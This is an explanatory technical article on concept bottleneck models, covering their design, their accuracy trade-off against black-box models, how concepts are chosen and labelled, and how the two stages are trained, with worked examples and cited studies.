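# Concept bottleneck models: how they are built and what they cost in accuracy against black-box models

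## What a concept bottleneck model is and what it is compared with

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first estimates a short list of properties, called concepts, with names people can read, such as "mentions poor sleep" or "has a curved beak". It then predicts the answer using only those estimates. The usual alternative is a black-box model, which goes from input to answer with no intermediate step a person can read. Large neural networks and random forests are common examples. People build concept bottleneck models so they can see what a prediction is based on and correct it. Machine-learning researchers have long disagreed about whether these models must be less accurate than black-box models, and part of the disagreement is over which models to compare.

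### The two stages

The usual notation, y = f(g(x)), comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Here x is the input, such as a review, an X-ray or a set of survey answers. The concept predictor g turns x into a handful of concept values, and the label predictor f computes the final answer y from those values alone.

Each stage has its own score. Task accuracy is how often the final answer is right on unseen cases. Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concept values match the reference values, which usually come from human labellers. A model can have high task accuracy and low concept accuracy, or the reverse.

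In an invented example, a model predicts from a restaurant review whether the reviewer gave a good rating. It has three yes/no concepts: the review mentions service, the ambience is pleasant, and the food has good texture. The label predictor gives them weights of −1.2, +1.0 and +0.8, with a bias of 0. It adds up the weights of the concepts present to get a score s, then converts s to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

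For a review that complains about a slow waiter and praises the room, the concept predictor outputs (1, 1, 0), the score is −1.2 + 1.0 = −0.2, and the predicted chance of a good rating is 0.45. If someone reads the review and decides that the praise was sarcastic, they can change the ambience value from 1 to 0, which lowers the score to −1.2 and the chance to 0.23. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the answer is called an intervention.

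With three yes/no concepts there are only eight possible cases, so the whole label predictor fits in a small table.

| Mentions service | Pleasant ambience | Good texture | Score | Chance of a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
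| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The table is easy to check, but it also shows the model's limitation. Two reviews with the same three values get the same prediction, however different they are. A reviewer who loved the room and was furious about the bill gets 0.73, because there is no concept for price. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, formally states the underlying assumption that the answer must be independent of the input given the concept values. Once you know the concepts, you should learn nothing more about the rating by rereading the review. A concept list's completeness is how close it comes to meeting this assumption. When the list is incomplete, the missing information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or carried by concept values that are supposed to mean something else, which is called leakage.

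### The rivals

Logistic regression is the simplest model for comparison, and the invented label predictor above is an example. It multiplies each input variable by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Each weight can be interpreted directly. In the example, a pleasant ambience multiplies the odds of a good rating by e^1.0, about 2.7, with the other concepts held fixed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that logistic regression is often hard to beat on tabular data, where every column already means something by itself (age, number of past strokes). It is much less suited to raw text or images, because a single word or pixel gives little information about the answer.

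A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often several hundred. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions about the input ("is age above 50?"), with an answer at the end of each path. Training grows each tree on a random resample of the data and limits each split to a random subset of the variables, so the trees make different mistakes, and averaging their votes cancels many of them out. A person can follow one small tree, but not hundreds at once. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented the method, remarked that doctors have no way to interpret a black box of fifty trees (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*).

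A neural network passes the input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error on the final answer. The network builds its own intermediate features in the process, and nothing in training pushes those features to match anything people have a name for. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that decision trees do not fit into this kind of training. This is one reason designers who want a readable model that still learns from raw data start from a neural network and constrain it.

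A concept bottleneck model often combines these, with a neural network as g and something close to logistic regression as f. The most informative comparison is therefore usually with the same neural network without the bottleneck. If the two models also differ in size or pretraining, the comparison no longer isolates the bottleneck's effect on accuracy.

These comparisons often use four measures. Accuracy is the share of unseen cases that the model predicts correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases flagged as positive that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. RMSE, the root mean square error, is used for numerical predictions.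 It is the square root of the average squared error, in the same units as the predicted quantity.

All of these depend on which cases are in the test set. Rudin and colleagues describe an AUC from in vitro fertilisation that was too high because the sample included many "obvious" cases. Concept accuracy has a similar weakness. Panousis and Marcos (2026) warn in *Clarity* that a model can score very well by marking nearly every concept as absent, because most concepts are absent from most inputs. They prefer to measure the share of concepts marked as present that really are present.

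### Three things that go by the name of interpretability

"Interpretable" can describe three different properties of a concept bottleneck model, and a model can have one without the others.

A readable label predictor is the easiest to get. If f is a weighted sum of a few concepts, anyone can see how the concept values produce the answer. The predictor is no longer readable if f is a neural network or there are thousands of concepts.

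A readable concept predictor is much rarer. In most of these models g is a deep network, and nobody can say how it predicts that a review describes a pleasant ambience. Knab and colleagues call this selective interpretability, meaning that readers can follow the reasoning from the concepts to the final prediction, but not from the input to the concepts.

A concept may also not mean what its users think it means. In the invented example, "mentions service" has a weight of −1.2, which seems odd because mentioning service is neutral. People may mostly bring up service when it was bad, or the concept predictor may have learned to detect an irritated tone. The weight would look the same either way. But in the second case, a user who corrects the concept after checking whether the review mentions a waiter gives f a value with a different meaning from the values it was trained on.

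This third property is the hardest to verify, and there is good reason to doubt that published models have it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used the standard image benchmark, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotated attributes such as beak shape. They trained ordinary classifiers on the human attribute annotations alone, without the images. The best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept-based models is more than 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because the annotations are noisy (one crowd worker per image) and an image model may pick up differences of degree that a yes/no label omits. Still, the gap is large enough that the named attributes alone are unlikely to account for the models' accuracy.

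### From 2009 to 2020

The two-stage design is older than the term "concept bottleneck model". Kumar, Berg and colleagues used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009) to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as gender, age, hair colour and eyeglasses, and a final classifier compared the two lists of trait scores. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of uncontrolled photographs, this cut the previous best error rate by 23.92%, making a concept-based model the most accurate one available for a while. Kumar and colleagues observed that many cues to identity are hard to put into words, so they added a second set of classifiers that scored how much parts of a face resembled those of particular reference people. Using both sets cut the previous best error rate by 31.68%.

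In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes for a different purpose. It described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes and showed that a system could recognise animals it had never seen in training, given only their descriptions.

End-to-end neural networks then overtook the attribute models. On the face benchmark, DeepFace reached 97.35%, according to the comparison in *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016), and *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reached 99.63% with a network that maps a face directly to a point in space and compares distances. Koh and colleagues trace the perceived trade-off between accuracy and concepts to results like these. But the results are rather weak evidence about bottlenecks, because the newer networks differed from the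 attribute models in nearly everything, not only in lacking a concept layer. The 2009 systems used hand-designed image features and about a thousand labelled examples per attribute, while DeepFace trained on 4 million images and FaceNet on 200 million.

Researchers continued to use attributes mainly to recognize unseen classes. Even there, according to Panousis and Marcos, they moved from 2013 onward to methods that improved task accuracy but predicted individual attributes less accurately. Koh and colleagues revived the approach by putting a modern deep network in front of the concept layer. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

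### The dispute over a necessary trade-off

Breiman argued in a 2001 essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling that accuracy and simplicity conflict, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued the opposite for years. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she urged people to build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues wrote that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability".

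Rudin's case is partly practical. A readable model exposes errors in the data, and fixing them makes the next model better. Her own example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from very messy records. Boosting and support vector machines, which are more complex, did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could criticise the logistic regression model, and their criticism improved the dataset. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac and told Breiman in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception.

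Breiman and Rudin also had different simple models in mind. Breiman meant linear models and the decision trees of his day, which an algorithm grew one split at a time and never revised. Rudin includes trees optimised as a whole, and additive models, which fit a separate curve to each variable and add the curves up. She grants that a gap would appear if Breiman's models were the only options.

Rudin's 2025 essay limits her claim that the trade-off vanishes to noisy problems, where identical inputs can have different outcomes (who will reoffend, who will repay a loan). She puts vision and language in a second group, where the input determines the answer (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair), and says that enormously complex neural networks dominate there. The 2021 survey had gone further, claiming that readable networks lose no accuracy even in computer vision. By the 2025 criterion,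 a readable model is promising for predicting someone's future depression score from a questionnaire, but less obviously so for classifying the sentiment of a clearly worded review.

Researchers mostly report that concept bottleneck models are less accurate than black-box models. Knab and colleagues call the trade-off persistent and attribute it to incomplete concept lists. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a drop in accuracy as a frequent result of the design. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, write that the models often trail their black-box counterparts significantly after controlling for leakage. Controlling for leakage matters because a model that matches a black box by passing extra information through its concepts has not shown that a model can be readable without losing accuracy.

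The accuracy gap can be modest when measured under matched conditions. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) compares ways of grading pain in sheep from their faces, including a model with a bottleneck of eight numbers. The bottleneck model reached a kappa (agreement with the reference labels beyond chance) of 0.524, against 0.578 for an attention-based model and 0.609 for a network that gives no explanation. These differences are about one standard deviation across the five test folds, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.900 for an additive model, another kind of readable model, and 0.917 for the black box.

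A third way to describe the tradeoff is by the expert labour that a readable model requires. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes Rudin's argument to imply that readable models can match opaque ones, but only after specialists have built in their knowledge of the subject. This fits concept bottleneck models well, since somebody has to choose the concepts and get them labelled.

### The Rashomon set

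The theoretical core of Rudin's argument is the observation that a dataset usually admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all such models. Formally, given a class of models F, a reference model f* (normally the best one found) and a small tolerance ε, it contains every f in F with

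Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argued that accurate simple models often exist before anyone has found one. If the set of models nearly as accurate as the best is large enough to contain a complicated model and everything within some distance of it, and simple models can approximate complicated ones to within that distance, then the set contains at least one simple model. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, added a reason to expect large sets in noisy problems. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which leads analysts to choose simpler classes, where a larger fraction of all models is good. Across 19 datasets, they found that this fraction fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

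The second supposition is the one to worry about with a concept bottleneck. A shallow tree with access to every column can approximate a complicated function of those columns, but a function of three restaurant concepts cannot approximate a function of the whole review if the review's verdict also depends on the price. A problem may have many accurate, readable models, none of which predicts from the concepts that somebody chose in advance. This largely explains how Rudin can be right about tabular data while studies of bottleneck models keep finding an accuracy gap.

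Rudin and colleagues pass on a simple way to gauge the size of the set, which is to run several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, and see whether they score about the same. If they do, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. The test doesn't show whether a given concept list is adequate.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the idea to the two-stage design. Their loss is the sum of the task and concept errors, and a model belongs to the set if its loss is within 0.03 of the reference, roughly 1.5 percentage points on each kind of accuracy. The full set is too big to list, so they look for ten members that differ from one another as much as possible. All ten share one frozen, pretrained image network, and each has its own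 small set of trainable weights. Training reduces the losses of the worst of the ten and penalises all ten for producing similar concept values.

On five image datasets, the ten models stayed within the tolerance and mostly relied on a wider range of concepts than models from other methods. On a dataset of animal photographs, the models' lists of their ten strongest concepts covered 59 different concepts in total, against 43 when the researchers simply retrained from different random starting points. One model recognised a beaver largely by absent traits (it does not fly and has no stripes), and another partly by its chewing teeth and small size. On a dataset of celebrity faces with only six concepts, every method that produced qualifying models used all six.

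The reference model in this work is itself a concept bottleneck model, so a model belongs to the set if it performs nearly as well as the best bottleneck found. Membership doesn't show how its performance compares with a black box's. The result does undermine the habit of treating one model's explanation as the only one. If ten models give the same answers for different reasons, the weights of any one of them describe how that model identifies beavers, which may not reflect what beavers are actually like.

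On the celebrity faces, a measure of unequal treatment between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 across ten models of similar accuracy, so a developer could choose the fairest with almost no loss of accuracy. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also cherry-pick the model whose explanations look most respectable, and they suggest fixing the selection criteria beforehand or reporting all ten models next to the chosen one.

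## Choosing the concepts and getting them labelled

The concept list limits what the label predictor can use, and the concept labels determine what each concept comes to mean. Knab and colleagues separate the decision about which properties the model should use from the decision about how it should recognise them in the data. A builder can get one right and the other wrong. For example, "mentions poor sleep" may be a sensible concept for predicting depression, but it is useless if the labellers marked it as present in every text that mentions a bed.

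### Where the concepts come from

Subject experts can write the list of concepts. Their concepts tend to be meaningful and easy to check, but someone has to label the training cases for every concept, so the annotation cost grows in proportion to the length of the list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, blame this cost for the shortage of suitable datasets. Of the 123 papers they reviewed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs.

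Sometimes a profession already has a set of concepts that a model can use. Dermatologists screening for melanoma look for named patterns, such as streaks and dots, and a dataset of 2,022 skin images uses seven of these patterns as concepts. Other medical datasets record 10 signs of joint damage in knees or 14 findings in chest X-rays, and psychiatric researchers can start from a list of symptoms. An existing scheme comes with definitions and people trained to apply them, but it was made for human use and may omit signals that a neural network would pick up.

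A language model can write a list of concepts in seconds. The usual prompt names the classes and asks for features that distinguish them. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, object that such lists may reflect what the class names suggest rather than what is in the data. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that some of the concepts are irrelevant or impossible to see. For example, one list for classifying bird photographs included "a loud, harsh cry".

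The remaining option is to find patterns first and name them afterwards. De Santis and colleagues start from a trained black-box model and use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A multimodal language model then names the features and labels a selection of images. The resulting models beat earlier concept bottleneck models that used equally few concepts per decision. But the builder can't ask for a particular concept, and a name added later may fit badly.

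Cagliyan and colleagues discover concepts in text instead. A vision-language model writes several captions for each photograph, a filter removes any class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The researchers then delete one phrase at a time, measure how much the correct class's score falls, and group the influential phrases by meaning. Every concept is therefore a phrase from the captions. Systems that classify text can also generate their own concepts, and some builders ask users to approve each candidate before adding it to the list.

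### How much accuracy a concept list allows

Suppose the concepts are hard, which means that the concept predictor passes on only yes or no. Three such concepts then allow only eight different predictions, as in the restaurant example, whatever kind of model the label predictor is. The best it can do for each combination of values is to give the most common answer among the cases that share it, which sets an upper limit on task accuracy:

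accuracy ≤ Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c)

Here c is a combination of concept values, P(c) is the share of cases that have it, and max_y P(y | c) is the share of those cases with the most common answer. The table applies the formula to 1,000 invented restaurant reviews, using the three concepts from the earlier example.

| Mentions service | Pleasant ambience | Good texture | Reviews | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Most that can be right |
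|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 53 | 27 | 53 |

The last column adds up to 682, so no label predictor can be right more than 68.2% of the time on these reviews. Always answering "good" would score 51.2%. The weighted sum from the earlier example picks the more common answer in seven rows and gives exactly 0.50 in the first. If it answers "bad" in that row, it scores 68.2%, and a neural network in its place could not do better.

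A better list of concepts could raise the accuracy ceiling more. Suppose that 70 of the 200 reviews in the first row complain about the price, and 65 of those give a bad rating, while 85 of the other 130 give a good one. Adding price as a fourth concept would split the row in two and get 65 + 85 = 150 reviews right instead of 110, which raises the ceiling to 72.2%. Splitting a row never lowers the ceiling, but it doesn't always raise it. If 60% of the pleasant-ambience reviews that complain about the price are good, against 79% of those that don't, "good" remains the best prediction for both groups. The ceiling then stays the same, although the predicted probabilities become more precise.

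Soft concepts pass on a probability or a raw score, so the limit of eight predictions doesn't apply to them. A label predictor can treat an ambience value of 0.71 differently from 0.73, so two reviews with the same yes/no values can get different predictions. Some of the extra accuracy may reflect real differences of degree, and some may be leakage.

A concept list can have a high ceiling without being good. For example, the concept "the reviewer would come back" almost restates the rating, so including it would push the ceiling close to 100%, but users would learn very little about the reasons for the rating.

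The formula is also hard to apply to long lists. The usual list for the bird photographs has 112 concepts, which allow about 5 × 10^33 combinations, but there are only 11,788 photographs. If a combination occurs only once in the sample, its most common answer is right by definition, so the calculated ceiling can approach 100% without meaning anything. Saralajew and colleagues made a more useful check on the birds by predicting the answer from the human concept labels alone, though this can underestimate the ceiling if the classifiers are poor. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes another check, an entropy-based score that builders can calculate before training to measure how well a concept set suits a dataset.

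Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete concept list by inventing a task whose complete list they knew. They generated images of two types of cartoon robot and wrote the rule that linked body parts to type. One relevant part was the foot, which was pointy or flat and came in ten varieties. One model used the seven concepts in the rule, and another used 12 concepts that annotators might have listed from the training images, which showed only six of the ten varieties of foot.

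| Concept list | Accuracy | Accuracy with every concept value corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The seven concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Twelve concepts, six foot varieties only | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Black-box network, no concepts | 88% | not applicable |

Correcting every concept value removes the concept predictor's mistakes, so the second column shows roughly how accurate a model can be with each list. After correction, only the model with the complete list beat the black box. The model with the incomplete list was still right on only 77% of robots with an unfamiliar variety of foot, against 92% of the others. All six foot concepts were correctly "no" for the robots with unfamiliar feet, and no concept in the list recorded whether the foot was pointy. A single broader concept, "pointy foot", would have covered the new varieties too.

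### How many concepts people can use

Each additional yes/no concept doubles the number of possible combinations but gives the user one more thing to check. The best-known limit, 32 concepts, comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). They showed photographs of scenes to 125 online workers. One group saw example images instead of concepts. The others marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present and then used the concepts' weights to guess which of four classes a model had predicted.

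| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. The figure of 32 therefore comes mainly from stated preferences. Recognition was already worse at 16 concepts than at 8, and nobody had to work through 64. Participants also varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points, and the explanations they judged used weighted concepts to describe a black-box model. I read the study as evidence that shorter lists are easier to use, with no sharp cut-off at 32.

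Later user studies have used much shorter lists. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, cite this work as their reason for using only six concepts per task. Their models reached 92.3% accuracy at separating fraudulent from legitimate emails and 81.4% at telling two species of sparrow apart. Six yes/no concepts give 64 combinations, which can be enough for two classes, but distinguishing 200 bird species would require at least eight concepts.

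Models built for benchmarks have used longer lists of concepts. Debole and colleagues report that some originally used up to ten thousand machine-written concepts for the bird dataset, and that accuracy fell when all methods had to use the standard 112. They suspect that a longer list lets more information through even when the concepts mean nothing. One response is to limit the number of concepts behind each prediction instead of the length of the list, and De Santis and colleagues propose a measure for this. A user then has only a few concepts to check for each prediction, but they can differ from one prediction to the next.

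### Labels for each case and labels for each class

Labelling 11,788 bird photographs for 112 concepts takes about 1.3 million judgements, while labelling the 200 species takes only 22,400. Koh and colleagues had labels for individual photographs but considered them noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of a species were labelled "striped breast", they gave all of them that label.

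Giving every image of a species the same concept labels causes problems when a bird is photographed from behind. The breast isn't in the picture, but the label for "striped breast" is still "yes", and training penalises the concept predictor for predicting "no". With no stripes visible, the predictor can only reduce its error by identifying the species from its back and tail and inferring what the breast looks like. Its output then indicates that the bird belongs to a species with a striped breast, so the first stage has already done much of the classification meant for the second.

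Concept accuracy can hide the problem. If 30 of 100 photographs of striped-breasted birds are taken from behind, a concept predictor that reports stripes only when they are visible matches the class-level labels on 70. One that identifies the species and infers the stripes matches all 100, so its measured accuracy is higher. This second predictor also makes interventions risky, because a user who sees no stripes and changes the value to "no" pushes the model away from the right species.

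Copied labels also make a list of concepts look more complete than it is. They give each species exactly one combination of values, so the accuracy ceiling calculated from them is 100% unless two species share the same combination. This probably explains why Debole and colleagues call the 112 concepts sufficient for identifying the species, while the classifiers of Saralajew and colleagues, which used labels for individual photographs, reached only 37.5%.

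The equivalent mistake with psychiatric data would be to label everything written by people diagnosed with depression as "mentions poor sleep", which would make the concept a copy of the diagnosis. Class-level labels are safe only if the concept holds for every member of the class and is evident in every input. They are also suited to recognizing unseen classes, as in the work of Lampert and colleagues.

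When people label each case individually, they should record what the input shows and have a separate answer for "cannot tell". The bird dataset has a "not visible" option, and the chest X-ray dataset has "not mentioned". Treating either as "no" would record a guess as an observation. Annotators also make mistakes and disagree about individual cases. Skirzyński and colleagues found subjective concepts in eight of the ten most widely used datasets, including a dataset of restaurant reviews.

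Even accurate case-level labels may not be enough if a concept is harder to recognise than the class it helps predict. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concepts and classes using normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, adjusted for how common the positives are. The median was 2.3% for the bird concepts and 65.9% for the species. In photographs of rooms, toilets, showers and bathtubs were all harder to recognise than bathrooms. These results may exaggerate the gap, because the concept classifiers were simple linear models on top of a general-purpose image network. Still, a network might recognise the bathroom first and infer the toilet from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes.

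### Labels from foundation models

Foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, can label individual cases in place of people. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns a photograph and a phrase such as "striped breast" into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as the concept score. Grounding DINO takes a phrase and draws a box around the matching part of the image. A chat model that accepts images, such as LLaVA, can answer whether the concept is present.

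Debole and colleagues compared all three with human labels on computer-generated coloured shapes, celebrity faces and the bird photographs. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts.

| Labelling model | Coloured shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

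The results are worst for the shapes, even though people can label them easily, so good labels on one dataset are weak evidence of good labels on another. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial images were too different from the models' training data.

Task accuracy doesn't reliably reveal bad concept labels. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, a model trained on LLaVA's labels reached an F1 of 0.95, the same as a model trained on human labels. On the shapes, a model trained on CLIP's scores reached 0.96, compared with 0.99 for one trained on human labels.

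*Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), tested whether a few human labels could fix the problem. Their method ignores the foundation model's concept labels and uses only its embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together for similar images. For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the value for a new image from the human-labelled images near it. The similarity between two images at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2ρ²), where the length scale ρ is fitted to the data. With ρ = 1, an image at distance 1 has a relative similarity of 0.61, and one at distance 3 has 0.01. A linear model then predicts the answer from the concept values.

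The researchers started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340, between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. Their method also chose which concepts to have labelled next, starting with those it was least certain about. The table gives the task F1, then the concept AUC, averaged over three runs. The fourth dataset contains photographs of skin lesions.

| Source of concept labels | Coloured shapes | Celebrity faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
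|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, all images | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.91 | 0.69, 0.97 |
| Humans, 340 images | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.65, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.84 |
| CLIP scores | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.67, 0.45 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.43, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.91 |
| Humans, 340 images, plus CLIP embeddings | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.82 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.92 |

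With 340 labelled images, the combined method had better concept values than the purely machine-labelled models on all four datasets, and it came fairly close to full human labelling on three. On the fourth, faces, it scored 0.82 against 0.93 for full human labelling. For skin lesions, the machine labels were hardly better than chance, which is a reason for caution in other specialised fields. The high task score on the birds is probably due in good part to CLIP's pretraining, and not only to the labels.

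The concept probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that a concept with a predicted probability of 0.7 was present about 70% of the time. But the Gaussian process isn't always necessary. Debole and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the same embeddings and the same number of labelled images. These did about as well in two of eight comparisons, so they are worth trying first. Labelling even 340 images can be a lot of work. For the birds, labelling all 112 concepts on each image takes 38,080 judgements.

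The labelling models in these studies were fairly small or old, and newer ones may do better. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports accurate concept predictions after fine-tuning. But average accuracy can hide poor labels for an important concept. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model and a simulated expert correct the concept values, and both were right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement in task accuracy and the language model's only 11%, because the language model was close to chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Anyone checking machine labels against a human-labelled sample should therefore calculate agreement separately for each concept, and relabel or drop concepts that are close to chance.

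## Training the two stages

Each training case has an input x, concept labels c and an answer y. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalising wrong concept values. The layers up to and including the resized one become the concept predictor g, and the layers after it become the label predictor f. The builder can train the two stages independently, sequentially or jointly.

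### Three schemes and their losses

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. L_C is the loss for one concept value, and L_Y is the loss for the answer. For yes/no values, the usual loss is −log of the probability the model gave the correct value, and for numbers it is the squared error. The subscript i stands for a training case and j for a concept.

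Independent training fits each stage to the human labels:

g minimises Σ_i Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij)

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)

In independent training, the label predictor learns from correct concept values, but on new cases it receives predicted ones. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that this mismatch can lower accuracy. Suppose the restaurant model's concept predictor recognises "good texture" barely better than chance. Independent training still gives the concept its weight of +0.8 because the human labels were informative, so every prediction includes a term that is mostly noise.

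Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its predictions:

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)

Now the weight for "good texture" would shrink towards zero. But the concept predictor g is usually more accurate on the cases it was trained on than on new ones, so f may still rely too heavily on its predictions. A common remedy is to split the training cases into, say, five parts and predict the concepts in each part with a g trained on the other four.

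Joint training fits both stages at once:

f and g minimise Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij) ]

Errors in the final answer now change g as well as f. If a concept value would predict the answer better by meaning something slightly different from its label, training shifts it toward that meaning, and only the second term counteracts the shift.

### The weight λ

λ sets how strongly training penalizes concept values that differ from the concept labels. Suppose training could produce two versions of a model. Version A has a task loss of 0.40 and a total concept loss of 0.30. Version B predicts the answer better, with a task loss of 0.30, but its concept values match the labels less closely, with a total concept loss of 0.90.

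| λ | Joint loss of A | Joint loss of B | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.200 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.430 | 0.390 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.403 | 0.309 | B |

Joint training weights the concept losses by λ. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer, whose units need not correspond to the concepts. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit, because the concept losses outweigh the task loss.

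Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee X-rays and 0.01 for birds. The formula adds up the losses of all the concepts, so these values are closer in effect than they look. With ten X-ray concepts, a λ of 1 gives the average concept loss a weight of 10, and with 112 bird concepts, a λ of 0.01 gives it a weight of 1.12. A λ copied from a paper with a different number of concepts can therefore have a very different effect.

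When the researchers tried a concept penalty weight of 0.01 on the X-rays, the concept values drifted so far that replacing them with the correct ones made the predictions slightly worse. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on computer-generated shapes to measure how leakage grows as the penalty weakens. A builder can test the same weights and compare task accuracy with concept accuracy at each one.

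### What the first stage passes on

For a yes/no concept, the concept predictor first computes a raw score, which can be any number. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, and a cut-off at 0.5 turns the probability into yes or no. The label predictor can take any of these three values as input.

| Raw score | Probability | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
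| 4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1 |

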